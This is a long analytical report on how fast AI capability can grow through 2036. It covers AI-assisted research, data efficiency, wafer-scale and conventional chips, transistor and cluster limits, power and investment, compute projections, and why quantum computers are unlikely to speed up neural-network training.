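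Critics reply that pre-training was held up only by a lack of larger clusters. The largest clusters grew from about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2022 to about 10²¹ in 2026, more than a hundredfold. Developers can also use long reasoning to produce training examples, so that the next model reaches the same answers with fewer tokens. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a given level of ability, depending on the test.

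Ord's account of where the gains came from fits the GPT-5 case well. His forecast is harder to judge. Epoch's November update still showed the ECI rising by 14 points a year, but he expected most of the slowdown to come from 2027 on. The ECI also might not reflect the problem he describes, because it measures what a model can do, not what it costs.

### What research by AI has added

If AI can find better methods itself, progress could speed up without many more chips. The best evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, mostly because of help from AI. The estimate relies on an internal index, but public ECI scores give a similar result. Anthropic's best score rose by about 11 points a year between February and November 2025, and by about 23 points a year from then until June 2026.

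Part of that was catching up. In August 2025 GPT-5 was more than 5 points ahead of Anthropic's best model, though each score is uncertain by a few points. The best score across all companies shows no similar acceleration. Claude Fable 5's record score in June 2026 was only half a point above the straight line Epoch had fitted to the records since September 2024.

If the whole industry had doubled its pace, that should have been visible by then. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method detected a doubling within two or three months when all models sped up together, but it also falsely detected acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. So AI has probably not yet doubled the speed of the whole field, although it may have done so at one company.

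The straight line also counts against a large speed-up because capability kept growing at the same rate while research effort increased greatly. The number of people working in AI laboratories has grown by about 140% a year since ChatGPT appeared, spending on experiments has risen steeply, and researchers now have help from AI. Either new ideas are getting harder to find, or researchers are short of something else, such as chips. AI assistance may be needed just to maintain the present pace.

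The parts of research that AI does not do also limit the gain. If AI does half the work ten times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, a project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the time it used to, which is 1.8 times as fast. At that share of the work, even infinitely fast AI would only double the pace. OpenAI's agents still fail at most research tasks that take a person two to eight hours, and people choose most of the research directions.

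Full automation would remove that limit, but progress would then accelerate only if new ideas did not become too hard to find. Epoch AI explains that published estimates do not show whether progress would accelerate. An acceleration is more likely if software has improved faster than those estimates assume, and less likely if the largest improvements help only with more training compute.

### How much people and models need to learn

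Children hear an estimated 2 million to 7 million words a year, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on as many words as a child hears. At 7 million a year, a 20-year-old has heard about 140 million words. Reading for an hour a day for ten years adds 55 million, for a total of about 200 million.

Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is some 55,000 times as many as a person learns from. By this comparison, people have far better sample efficiency, meaning they learn more from each example. Training sets have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

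LeCun estimates that a child takes in as many bytes through vision in four years as there are in a large language model's training text, which makes the difference in data look smaller. But people blind from birth also learn to speak, reason and hold skilled jobs, so visual data can't fully explain the difference. Evolution probably accounts for part of it.

The scaling law shows why a larger model can't simply make up for missing text. Two hundred million words are about 270 million tokens. Even with unlimited weights, the remaining error would be

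2085.43 / (270,000,000)^0.3658 ≈ 1.7

or about eleven times Chinchilla's reducible error. The smallest training sets behind the formula had 5 billion tokens, so the exact figure is unreliable. The formula also assumes ordinary training. At the first BabyLM Challenge in 2023, the best small models, trained on 100 million words or fewer, beat some models trained on trillions of words in the competition's language tests. Better methods can clearly improve sample efficiency, at least for grammar and simple comprehension.

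Compute can still replace some of the missing data. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that a model can train on the same text about four times with almost as much benefit as from new text, although further repeats soon add little. A model can also generate its own training data when a computer can check the results. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without studying any human games. With enough chips, it played more games in three days than a person could play in a lifetime.

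This works much less well where experience comes only from the real world. A company can't run its next five years a million times to find the best strategy, and a faster chip doesn't shorten a patient's recovery. People are still better than AI at work like this, so more compute may help least where AI is behind.

However, slow, expensive training may produce a model that learns quickly afterwards, at least on tasks short enough to fit into its working text. GPT-6 Astra, for example, needed fewer actions than the median human tester on nearly all the levels of ARC-AGI-3, whose games it had to work out as it played.

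### Three meanings of "early stage"

Even if AI is at an early stage, it may not advance quickly. Fusion power, for example, has been at an early stage since the 1950s. People who say AI is at an early stage may also mean any of three different things.

People who say AI is at an early stage may mean that most of the growth in compute is still to come. To support this, they need evidence about future chips, electricity and budgets, because past growth can't show how much is left. Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025* describes a study commissioned by Google DeepMind that extended the trends to 2030 and concluded that the likely obstacles could be overcome. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that the leading companies can still increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. Once they have most of it, their growth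 will depend on how many chips the world makes.

If training compute grows fivefold a year for four more years, it will increase 625-fold, and under the corrected scaling law reducible error will fall by 68%. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, the current growth rate of chip sales, it will increase 39-fold and reducible error will fall by 48%. Either would be a large improvement, but not an acceleration, because each further cut of the same proportion requires multiplying compute by the same factor again. If growth slows from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, compute will contribute only a little over half as much per year as before.

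Others mean that the way AI learns is still primitive. The human brain is good evidence for this. It learns language from a tiny fraction of the text AI is trained on, and by most estimates it does far less computing in a lifetime than xAI used to train Grok 4. A much better method must therefore be possible, unless evolution supplied most of what a child seems to learn. Continuing gains in efficiency also suggest that many improvements remain to be found.

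But nobody can tell from this when someone will find it. Rosenblatt had the right idea about deeper networks in the 1960s, and it took about fifty years to work well in practice. Stronger evidence would be a method that learns from as little data as a person does on small problems and keeps that advantage as researchers make the model larger. Such a method could narrow the human lead quickly on existing chips. It would also make the amount of hardware a worse guide to what AI can do.

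The last group means that quantum hardware is immature, which is true. This would matter to the AI forecast only if a quantum computer could do some calculation that AI needs and ordinary chips can't manage. Even then, immature hardware would be a reason to expect a longer wait rather than faster progress.

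## How much larger chips and clusters can get by 2036

AI computing can keep growing only if factories can make the chips, power companies can supply the electricity and investors will pay for both. Single chips have almost reached their largest possible area, and transistors are still shrinking, though slowly. Clusters have the most room to grow, and so far money, memory and power have limited them more than physics has.

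### More silicon on each chip

Factories make chips on wafers, round slices of silicon 300 mm across. A machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reticle, and projects a reduced image of it onto one field of the wafer, then moves to the next field. The largest field that standard machines can expose is 26 mm by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. This is called the reticle limit, and AI chips are already about that large. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, measures 814 square millimetres. The later B200 joins two chips of about that size with a link fast enough for programs to treat them as one. The newest machines can print finer patterns but expose a field only half as large.

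Large chips are also more likely to contain a flaw. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the chance that a chip of area A has none is

Y = exp(−A × D)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of one-square-centimetre chips have no defects. For a chip at the reticle limit of 8.58 square centimetres, the share is exp(−8.58 × 0.1), or about 42%. Nvidia can still sell chips with defects. The full H100 design has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on, so it can leave defective blocks off.

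The Californian company Cerebras makes a single chip from most of a wafer. Its Wafer Scale Engine covers 46,225 square millimetres, 54 times the reticle limit. The factory still prints the wafer field by field, but Cerebras adds wiring across the gaps where the factory would normally cut. At the same defect rate, such a chip has 46 defects on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 10²⁰, so it needs spare parts. The current version, the WSE-3, uses 900,000 small processors, or cores, out of about 970,000 on the wafer, according to Cerebras. Each core occupies a twentieth of a square millimetre, so a defect usually disables only one core, and the chip sends messages around it. AnandTech's *Cerebras Unveils Wafer Scale Engine Two (WSE2)* reported a yield of 100% for the previous version, which is possible only because a wafer with dozens of dead cores still counts as good.

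Chips can't get much larger than Cerebras's square chip, which has stayed the same size since 2019. A whole wafer has only about 1.5 times the chip's area, and the industry gave up its plans for larger, 450 mm wafers in the 2010s.

Making a chip larger doesn't give more arithmetic per unit of area either. ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Intros Faster WSE-3 Turbo Processor and First Rack-Scale CS-4 System* (2026) lists the WSE-3 at 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and about 27 kilowatts. That speed is for sparse calculations, in which the hardware skips zeros. Cerebras has published no figure for ordinary calculations, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). By Nvidia's own sparse figure for the B200, the WSE-3 is as fast as 28 B200s, with about 29 times the area of one B200 and 27 times the power draw. The two makers may assume different shares of zeros, but on these numbers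 the wafer does about as much arithmetic as ordinary chips with the same total area.

The main advantage of Cerebras's wafer-scale engine is that data travels a shorter distance. *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) describes how each core has 48 kilobytes of memory beside it and exchanges short messages with its four neighbours. Together the cores can read their memory at 21,000 terabytes per second, compared with about 8 for a B200.

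This matters most when a language model writes an answer. For every new token, the chip has to read all the weights that the model uses. If a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, a B200 can read them at most

8 terabytes per second / 0.1 terabytes = 80 times per second

so one user gets at most 80 tokens per second from one chip. Operators get round this partly by spreading the model over several chips, and they keep costs down by serving many users with each reading of the weights. On the wafer, reading the weights takes so little time that other delays set the speed. For its 2027 system, Cerebras promises up to 10,000 tokens per second for a single user, according to ServeTheHome's *Cerebras Talks Going Rack-Scale with Their WSEs at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

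The wafer's weakness is its memory capacity of 44 gigabytes, less than a quarter of a B200's attached memory. The model in this example therefore needs three wafers, and one with a trillion weights needs 23. Cerebras can also keep weights in a separate memory unit and send them to the wafer as needed, but the wafer's outside connection carries only 150 gigabytes per second, so refilling the wafer takes about 0.3 seconds.

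Researchers have mostly published measurements for physics rather than AI. *An MLIR Lowering Pipeline for Stencils at Wafer-Scale* (2026) timed a simulation of sound waves on one WSE-3. Matching its speed would take about half of ARCHER2, Britain's national supercomputer, even if the work divided perfectly among ARCHER2's processors. The WSE-3 was also faster than a group of graphics chips, though the researchers note that the code did not use those chips' full potential and that each chip's share of the problem was too small to be efficient. Such a simulation suits the WSE-3 unusually well, because each point depends only on the points around it.

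Customers value the speed. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of Cerebras systems through 2028, mainly to run models that reason at length. A model with the same weights gives essentially the same answers on a wafer as on ordinary chips, but faster. Speed can improve the answers indirectly, by letting a model reason for longer before the user loses patience, or by shortening the experiments that lead to a better model.

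### Smaller transistors

When a transistor switches, it charges or drains a tiny stretch of wire. The energy this takes is roughly

E = C × V²

where V is the voltage and C measures how much charge the wire and transistor hold per volt. For decades, engineers could lower the voltage as they made transistors smaller. Halving every dimension halved both C and V, so each switch took an eighth of the energy. In the mid-2000s voltages stopped falling at that rate, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. With V fixed, the same shrinkage saves only half the energy.

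Transistors are also shrinking more slowly than they used to. The names of manufacturing generations, such as "5 nm", no longer describe the size of any part of the transistor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began mass production of its 2 nm generation in late 2025 and plans the next full generation, A14, for 2028. It promises that 2 nm chips will use 25% to 30% less power than 3 nm chips at the same speed, and that A14 chips will use up to 30% less than 2 nm chips. If both promises hold, the energy per operation will have roughly halved between 2023 and 2028, an efficiency gain of about 15% a year.

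On-chip memory has shrunk even less. TSMC's smallest memory cell took up the same area in its main 3 nm process as at 5 nm, and 2 nm brought only a modest improvement. Cerebras's chips show the effect clearly because their area never changes:

| Version | Year | Process | Transistors | On-chip memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSE-1 | 2019 | 16 nm | 1.2 trillion | 18 GB |
| WSE-2 | 2021 | 7 nm | 2.6 trillion | 40 GB |
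| WSE-3 | 2024 | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 44 GB |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 2026 | 5 nm | 4 trillion | 44 GB |

The transistor count and memory of Cerebras's chip both more than doubled from the first version to the second. From the second to the third, the WSE-3, the transistor count rose by 54% and memory by only 10%. According to the specifications that ServeTheHome lists, the WSE-3 has 1.7 times the peak speed of its predecessor and uses 17% more power, which works out to about 12% more operations per joule each year. Cerebras advertised it as twice as fast at the same power.

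*Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that the WSE-3 Turbo runs the same circuits as the WSE-3 at twice the speed by using more power, not smaller transistors. Cerebras plans to stack ordinary memory chips on top of a later wafer, so that some of the area memory cells now take up could be used for arithmetic.

AI chips have improved faster than the transistors in them. The chips' operations per watt have risen by about 28% a year since 2010, partly because designers specialised them for matrix multiplication and used shorter numbers. A B200 does four times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. Numbers can't keep getting shorter for long, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values.

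Physical limits allow more improvement than these slowing trends suggest. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates the maximum efficiency of chips built from ordinary transistors. One of its methods starts from the energy lost in the wires, and another adds up the main energy uses of a chip designed purely for efficiency. The combined estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers, about 200 times the efficiency of chips in 2023, and is meant to be accurate only to within a factor of ten. If efficiency improves by 28% a year, chips would be 25 times as efficient in 2036 as in 2023 and would reach the limit in the mid-2040s. Engineers may run out of affordable improvements much earlier, but this limit alone should not stop progress before 2036.

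Other designs save energy by copying features of the brain. In-memory chips calculate where the weights are stored, and neuromorphic chips work only when a signal arrives, as neurons do. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps its memory next to its arithmetic units, recognised 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia chip from a comparable manufacturing generation, its designers reported in *Science* in 2023. But a NorthPole chip holds only 224 megabytes, so IBM used 16 of them to run a language model with 3 billion weights. In another IBM design, the electrical resistance of tiny cells represents the weights, and the current through them does the multiplication. This design reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule, and five of the chips, running a network of 45 million weights, transcribed speech almost as accurately as ordinary software. Intel's Hala Point, the largest neuromorphic system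 of its time, simulated up to 1.15 billion neurons on at most 2,600 watts in 2024. These results make it plausible that inference could use less energy, especially in small devices, but nobody has publicly trained a leading language model on any such chip.

### More chips, and the memory and links between them

The leading AI supercomputers have gained at least as much performance from adding chips as from improving them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that their performance had doubled every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in them grew 1.6-fold a year, according to Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months*, so each chip's speed must have grown by a similar factor.

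Growth has been faster since then. Epoch AI measures data centres in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The largest site had 100,000 in September 2024, and the largest in 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has 1.1 million. The record for computing power has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. The record for power capacity has doubled only every ten months, or 2.3-fold growth a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing per watt has therefore improved 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from building larger sites.

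The planned sites imply slower growth. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to be the largest in January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. That would be 3.4 times the capacity of Colossus 2 18 months earlier, whereas doubling every seven months would give almost six times. Companies may still announce a larger site, but they would have little time to build it by then.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, and a package that connects the stacks to the processor through thousands of fine wires. TSMC has announced that its largest packages will grow to about 9.5 times the reticle limit by 2027, with room for twelve or more memory stacks. Larger packages are now the main way to fit more silicon into one unit without making a wafer-sized chip.

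Supply of this memory is tight. Only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it, and it takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory. SK Hynix and Micron had each sold their entire 2026 output before the year began.

In 2024, Epoch's researchers expected packaging and high-bandwidth memory to limit chip production to about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI training by 2030, The Decoder reported. That now looks pessimistic, because the world already had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 2.5-fold growth a year, the total would pass 100 million in early 2028, though much of this hardware runs models instead of training them.

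Better memory and data links can help more than extra arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total chip speed grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. This is probably because newer chips move data much faster than older ones.

### How far one training run can spread

During training, the problem is traffic between chips, which constantly have to combine their partial results. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a model of the bottlenecks in AI data centres, calculates that reading training text from storage usually takes less than a megabyte per second, which is negligible.

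Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, worked out how data movement limits a single training run. When a company spreads the same calculation over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece. A matrix multiplication is like a cube whose volume is the amount of arithmetic and whose surface area is the amount of data that has to move in and out. Halving each side cuts the arithmetic to an eighth but the data only to a quarter, so each chip has to move twice as much data per operation. Once the pieces are small enough, the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

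By one estimate, a three-month run on H100s can use about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 40 times the compute used for Grok 4, before the chips start to work less efficiently. Larger runs are still possible.

Latency, the delay before a message arrives or a calculation starts, sets a harder limit. A training program can't begin a step until it has finished the one before, and within each step the layers must run in order. The paper assumes a model with 100 blocks, each with two matrix multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back, and a minimum of 9 millionths of a second for each multiplication and its communication. However many chips there are, one step then takes at least

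100 × 4 × 0.000009 = 0.0036 seconds

Three months has room for about 2.2 billion such steps. With 4 million tokens per step, the model can train on at most 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for 4.4 × 10¹⁴ weights at the usual 20 tokens per weight. The largest possible run is therefore

6 × (4.4 × 10¹⁴) × (8.8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

This limit rises with the square of the time available and the square of the number of tokens per step, and falls with the square of the latency. A nine-month run could therefore be nine times as large as a three-month run.

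Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated several improvements to see how far a three-month run could grow before its chips fell below 80% of their normal efficiency:

| Assumption | Largest efficient run |
|---|---|
| H100s with the links of 2024 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| One tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Nvidia's fastest links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| No better hardware, but much larger training steps | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

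The last row depends on how many tokens a model can usefully process before it updates its weights. More tokens make each update more accurate, but beyond a certain number the improvement is tiny. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume in their main case that this number grows slowly with the size of the training run. The last row uses a much faster growth rate that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reported for its own models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rate optimistic. Because the result depends on the square of such uncertain numbers, it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

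Hardware has since moved toward the third row. Nvidia's fastest links joined 8 chips in the systems the paper studied and 72 in the racks that followed. Reinforcement learning also eases the problem, because chips can generate separate attempts at a task without exchanging data at every layer. These limits will probably make the largest runs less efficient from the late 2020s but are unlikely to stop their growth before 2036.

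### Power, factories and money in 2026

The world's AI chips drew over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice as much as New York City. Connecting a data center to the grid often takes longer than building it. In 2025 the first Colossus site was running partly on mobile generators because the local grid could not supply enough power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, estimated that the largest training runs will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts each by 2030.

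Longer building times would also slow growth, because companies would have to fund a site years before knowing whether the previous generation of models had paid off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expected the gigawatt-scale Hyperion site to take four or five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch now expects it to open by the start of 2028, and Epoch AI (2025) found that builders can finish a gigawatt data centre in two years or less. Construction has therefore been less of an obstacle than it seemed, although dates still slip. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

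Chipmakers respond more slowly to demand. In January, TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, less than a tenth of what its four largest data-centre customers expect to spend. A new factory takes several years to build and equip, and TSMC would bear the loss if demand for AI chips collapsed in the meantime. Its caution limits how many chips anyone can buy before about 2029, regardless of price.

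Those four customers, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, invested over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. They expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year, most of it in AI. The combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, the cash left after investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the *Financial Times*.

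The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value in one day after reporting these results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion.

Companies still plan to spend heavily. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027. Finance.ua puts SpaceX's planned spending on its Colossus sites at $278 billion in that year alone. Epoch AI studied how Anthropic pays for its data centres and concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

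It will become one if the present growth continues. Four more years of 84% growth would take the four companies' annual investment to more than $8 trillion, over a quarter of the American economy in 2026. AI revenue would have to grow enormously to justify that. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could also take a larger share of existing hardware, but they already used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, so using all of it would give them only three to five times as much.

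### The largest training run in 2030 and 2036

Grok 4's training run, from 2025, is too old to start a projection from. At the usual fivefold growth a year, a run of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared by late 2026. Companies may have kept it secret, or growth may have slowed. Existing hardware gives a firmer basis. If Colossus 2 trained one model for three months (7.9 million seconds) at 35% of its rated speed, it could do

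1.1 million × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.35 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

The chips and buildings for such a cluster cost roughly $55 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of $35 billion for an Amazon site with 700,000 H100-equivalents.

The size of later runs depends on how much computing a dollar buys and how much a company spends on one cluster. The projections below multiply the two. "Better chips" covers everything that makes computing cheaper, including smaller transistors, better designs and numbers stored in fewer bits.

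In the slow case, investors lose patience and the planned sites open years late. Computing per dollar and spending on the largest cluster each grow 20% a year until 2030. After that, spending stays flat and chips improve by 15% a year, about the gain TSMC plans from manufacturing alone.

The middle case assumes that the sites planned for 2028 are delayed by about six months. Through 2030, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and spending grows 1.6-fold a year. After that, the yearly rates fall to 1.25-fold for chips and 1.1-fold for spending.

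In the fast case, chips keep improving at the recent rate of 1.49-fold a year through 2030, and spending grows 1.9-fold a year. After 2030, chips improve 1.35-fold a year and spending grows 1.2-fold, which assumes that AI has become profitable enough to pay for clusters costing trillions of dollars.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run at the end of 2030 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
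| Growth from better chips, 2026–2030 | 2.1 times | 3.8 times | 4.9 times |
| Growth from more spending, 2026–2030 | 2.1 times | 6.6 times | 13 times |
| Cost of the cluster in 2030 | $115 billion | $360 billion | $720 billion |
| Largest run at the end of 2036 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| Growth from better chips, 2030–2036 | 2.3 times | 3.8 times | 6.1 times |
| Growth from more spending, 2030–2036 | None | 1.8 times | 3 times |
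| Cost of the cluster in 2036 | $115 billion | $640 billion | $2.1 trillion |

In the middle and fast cases, buying more hardware matters most until 2030, and better chips matter most after that. Training for nine months instead of three would triple any of the compute figures with no extra spending on chips, but the company would wait longer for the model.

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, a 2024 Epoch AI report, concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, which matches the fast case for that year. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends past trends to a higher figure of about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the compute of 2025's largest models. Reaching that from what Colossus 2 can do now would require growth of 3.6-fold a year, faster than even the recent record for single sites.

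Electricity also makes the fast case look optimistic. At the Amazon site's ratio of 1.1 gigawatts to 700,000 H100-equivalents, a cluster the size of Colossus 2 would draw about 1.7 gigawatts. If computing per watt improves as fast as computing per dollar, power use grows in line with spending, to about 11 gigawatts in 2030 in the middle case and 22 in the fast case. The middle case is within the range that Epoch and EPRI expect, but the fast case is well above it. A company could divide the run among several sites, but it would then need very fast connections between them.

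The middle and fast cases also exceed 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the point at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected chips with 2024 links to lose efficiency, so both need better links or larger training steps by 2030. Even in 2036, the fast case stays below the hard latency limit for a three-month run.

Under the corrected scaling law, the slow case would remove about a third of the reducible error left in the largest run possible in 2026, the middle case about 60% and the fast case about 72%. The fast case's cluster would cost over three times as much as the middle case's in 2036, so most of the benefit of larger clusters would come well before spending reached trillions of dollars.

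## Whether a quantum computer could train or run neural networks faster

Larger chips do the arithmetic of a neural network faster without reducing the amount of arithmetic. Each step on a quantum computer is much slower than a step on an ordinary chip, so a quantum computer can finish sooner only if it needs far fewer steps.

Given enough time, an ordinary computer can always reach the same results as a quantum computer by storing all 2ⁿ amplitudes of n qubits and updating them after every operation. Fifty qubits require about 10¹⁵ numbers, roughly the most that the largest supercomputers can hold, and 300 qubits require more numbers than there are atoms in the visible universe.

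### Where quantum speedups come from

The best-known exponential speedup is Peter Shor's 1994 method for factoring large numbers, which works by finding how many steps a sequence takes to repeat. An example is the sequence A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B, with positions numbered from 0 to 7. The quantum computer puts all eight positions into superposition, looks up the letter at each position, and then measures the letter. If the result is B, positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 remain in superposition, with equal amplitudes.

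The next operation gives each number k from 0 to 7 a new amplitude. It turns the arrow for each remaining position j by j × k eighths of a circle, then adds the arrows together. For k = 1, the four arrows point a quarter turn apart and cancel. For k = 4, they all point the same way. Only k = 0 and k = 4 have nonzero amplitudes, and a measurement that returns 4 gives the period, 8/4 = 2. The procedure still needs few steps when the sequence is so long that an ordinary computer could search for a very long time without finding a repeat.

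The method works only because the sequence is certain to repeat, a kind of guarantee that computer scientists call a promise. Without a promise, the gains are much smaller, like the square-root saving of Grover's search. Scott Aaronson and colleagues proved in 2020 that if a quantum computer needs T looks at the input to solve a yes-or-no problem that has an answer for every possible input, an ordinary computer needs at most about T⁴.

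That left open the problems that have an answer for a large share of inputs but not all. Turturean (2026), in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, settled the question in November. Suppose that a quantum algorithm looks at a string of bits T times and then answers yes or no. Its chance of answering yes is a polynomial p in the bits, which means a sum of products of them, with at most d = 2T bits in each product. Turturean proved that at least one bit always has a noticeable influence on p:

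largest influence ≥ (Var(p)/d)⁷

The influence of a bit is the average squared change in p when that bit flips, and Var(p) measures how much p varies from one string to another. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate the quantum algorithm. It looks up the most influential bit, puts its value into p, and repeats this until p hardly varies. To come within ε of the right probability on all but a fraction δ of the strings, it needs at most

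(4T)⁸ / (ε¹⁴ × δ⁸) looks

For ten quantum looks, with ε and δ both 0.1, this bound is about 7 × 10³⁴, so it offers no practical way to replace a quantum computer. The bound matters because it grows as a power of T, whereas similar earlier bounds grew exponentially. An exponential speedup on a yes-or-no problem therefore needs a promise that only a tiny fraction of inputs satisfy, at least when speed is measured by the number of looks.

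According to Turturean, who works at a company called Physical Superintelligence, AI models produced the proof's mathematics in a run based on an unreleased Anthropic model, and the proof-checking program Lean verified the main theorem. In *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026) worked through the argument and published a simpler version with weaker numbers. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) proves the same result by a different method.

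The theorem doesn't rule out a large speedup for neural networks. It covers most inputs, but the weights of a trained network are a very unusual set of numbers and might contain a pattern that interference could exploit. It also covers only yes-or-no answers, whereas training must return a set of weights, and Blanc and colleagues point out that the corresponding statement is false for problems that ask for a solution. The theorem does show that size alone won't produce an exponential speedup of this kind. Somebody would have to find a special structure in neural networks, as Shor did in factoring.

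### What a quantum step costs

Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023), in *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, asked how large a quantum speedup has to be to be useful. They imagined a quantum computer that might exist in the coming decades, with 10,000 logical qubits that can all work at once and operations that each take 10 millionths of a second. They compared it with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020, and with a special-purpose chip of the same size.

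| | A100 | Special-purpose chip | Future quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second | 195 trillion | 550 trillion | 10,500 |
| Data in and out, gigabits per second | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

The quantum computer is so slow at arithmetic because each multiplication takes many steps in a row. Multiplying the main digits of two 16-bit numbers takes 200 steps, or two thousandths of a second, so one multiplier can do 500 multiplications per second. Each multiplier occupies about 474 logical qubits, most of which only prepare the special quantum states that error-corrected operations use up. The machine has room for 21 multipliers, which together do 10,500 multiplications per second.

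Suppose now that a problem requires N calls of some function on the quantum computer and N² calls on an ordinary one, the quadratic speedup that Grover's search offers. If each call takes M operations, the two times are

quantum: N × M / 10,500 seconds

ordinary: N² × M / (5.5 × 10¹⁴) seconds

They are equal when N = 5.5 × 10¹⁴ / 10,500, or about 5.2 × 10¹⁰ calls. This is the crossover point, and below it the ordinary chip is faster. Hoefler and colleagues allow a million seconds, or about two weeks, in which the quantum computer can do 1.05 × 10¹⁰ operations. That leaves

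(1.05 × 10¹⁰) / (5.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 0.2 operations per call

No function consists of a fifth of an operation. Even against the slower A100, the allowance is only 0.57.

Grover's method could conceivably search for good weights by running the network with many different settings. For a very small network of a million weights, each run takes about a million multiplications and additions, and by the same formula the quantum computer would need about 160,000 years to catch up with a single ordinary chip.

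Most of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. The comparison does not count its additions, and compares it with one chip rather than a data centre. One assumption favours the chip, which is that it can do all the operations in a call at the same time. If it had to do them one after another, a quadratic speedup would allow several thousand operations per call, but most of the arithmetic in a neural network runs very well in parallel.

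Faster quantum hardware would raise the number of operations allowed per call, which grows with the square of the hardware's speed. A machine a thousand times as fast could use about 200,000 operations per call, which is still too few for the million-weight network. A stronger speedup would also raise the limit. If the ordinary computer needed N³ calls, the original machine could use 45,800 operations per call, and with N⁴ it could use 2.8 million.

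Other specialists have drawn the same conclusion. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists problems for which there is good evidence of a more than quadratic speedup. The list includes factoring, simulating quantum systems, solving certain linear equations and finding patterns hidden in noisy data, but not training neural networks. The team of 21, which includes researchers from Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would have had good reason to include it.

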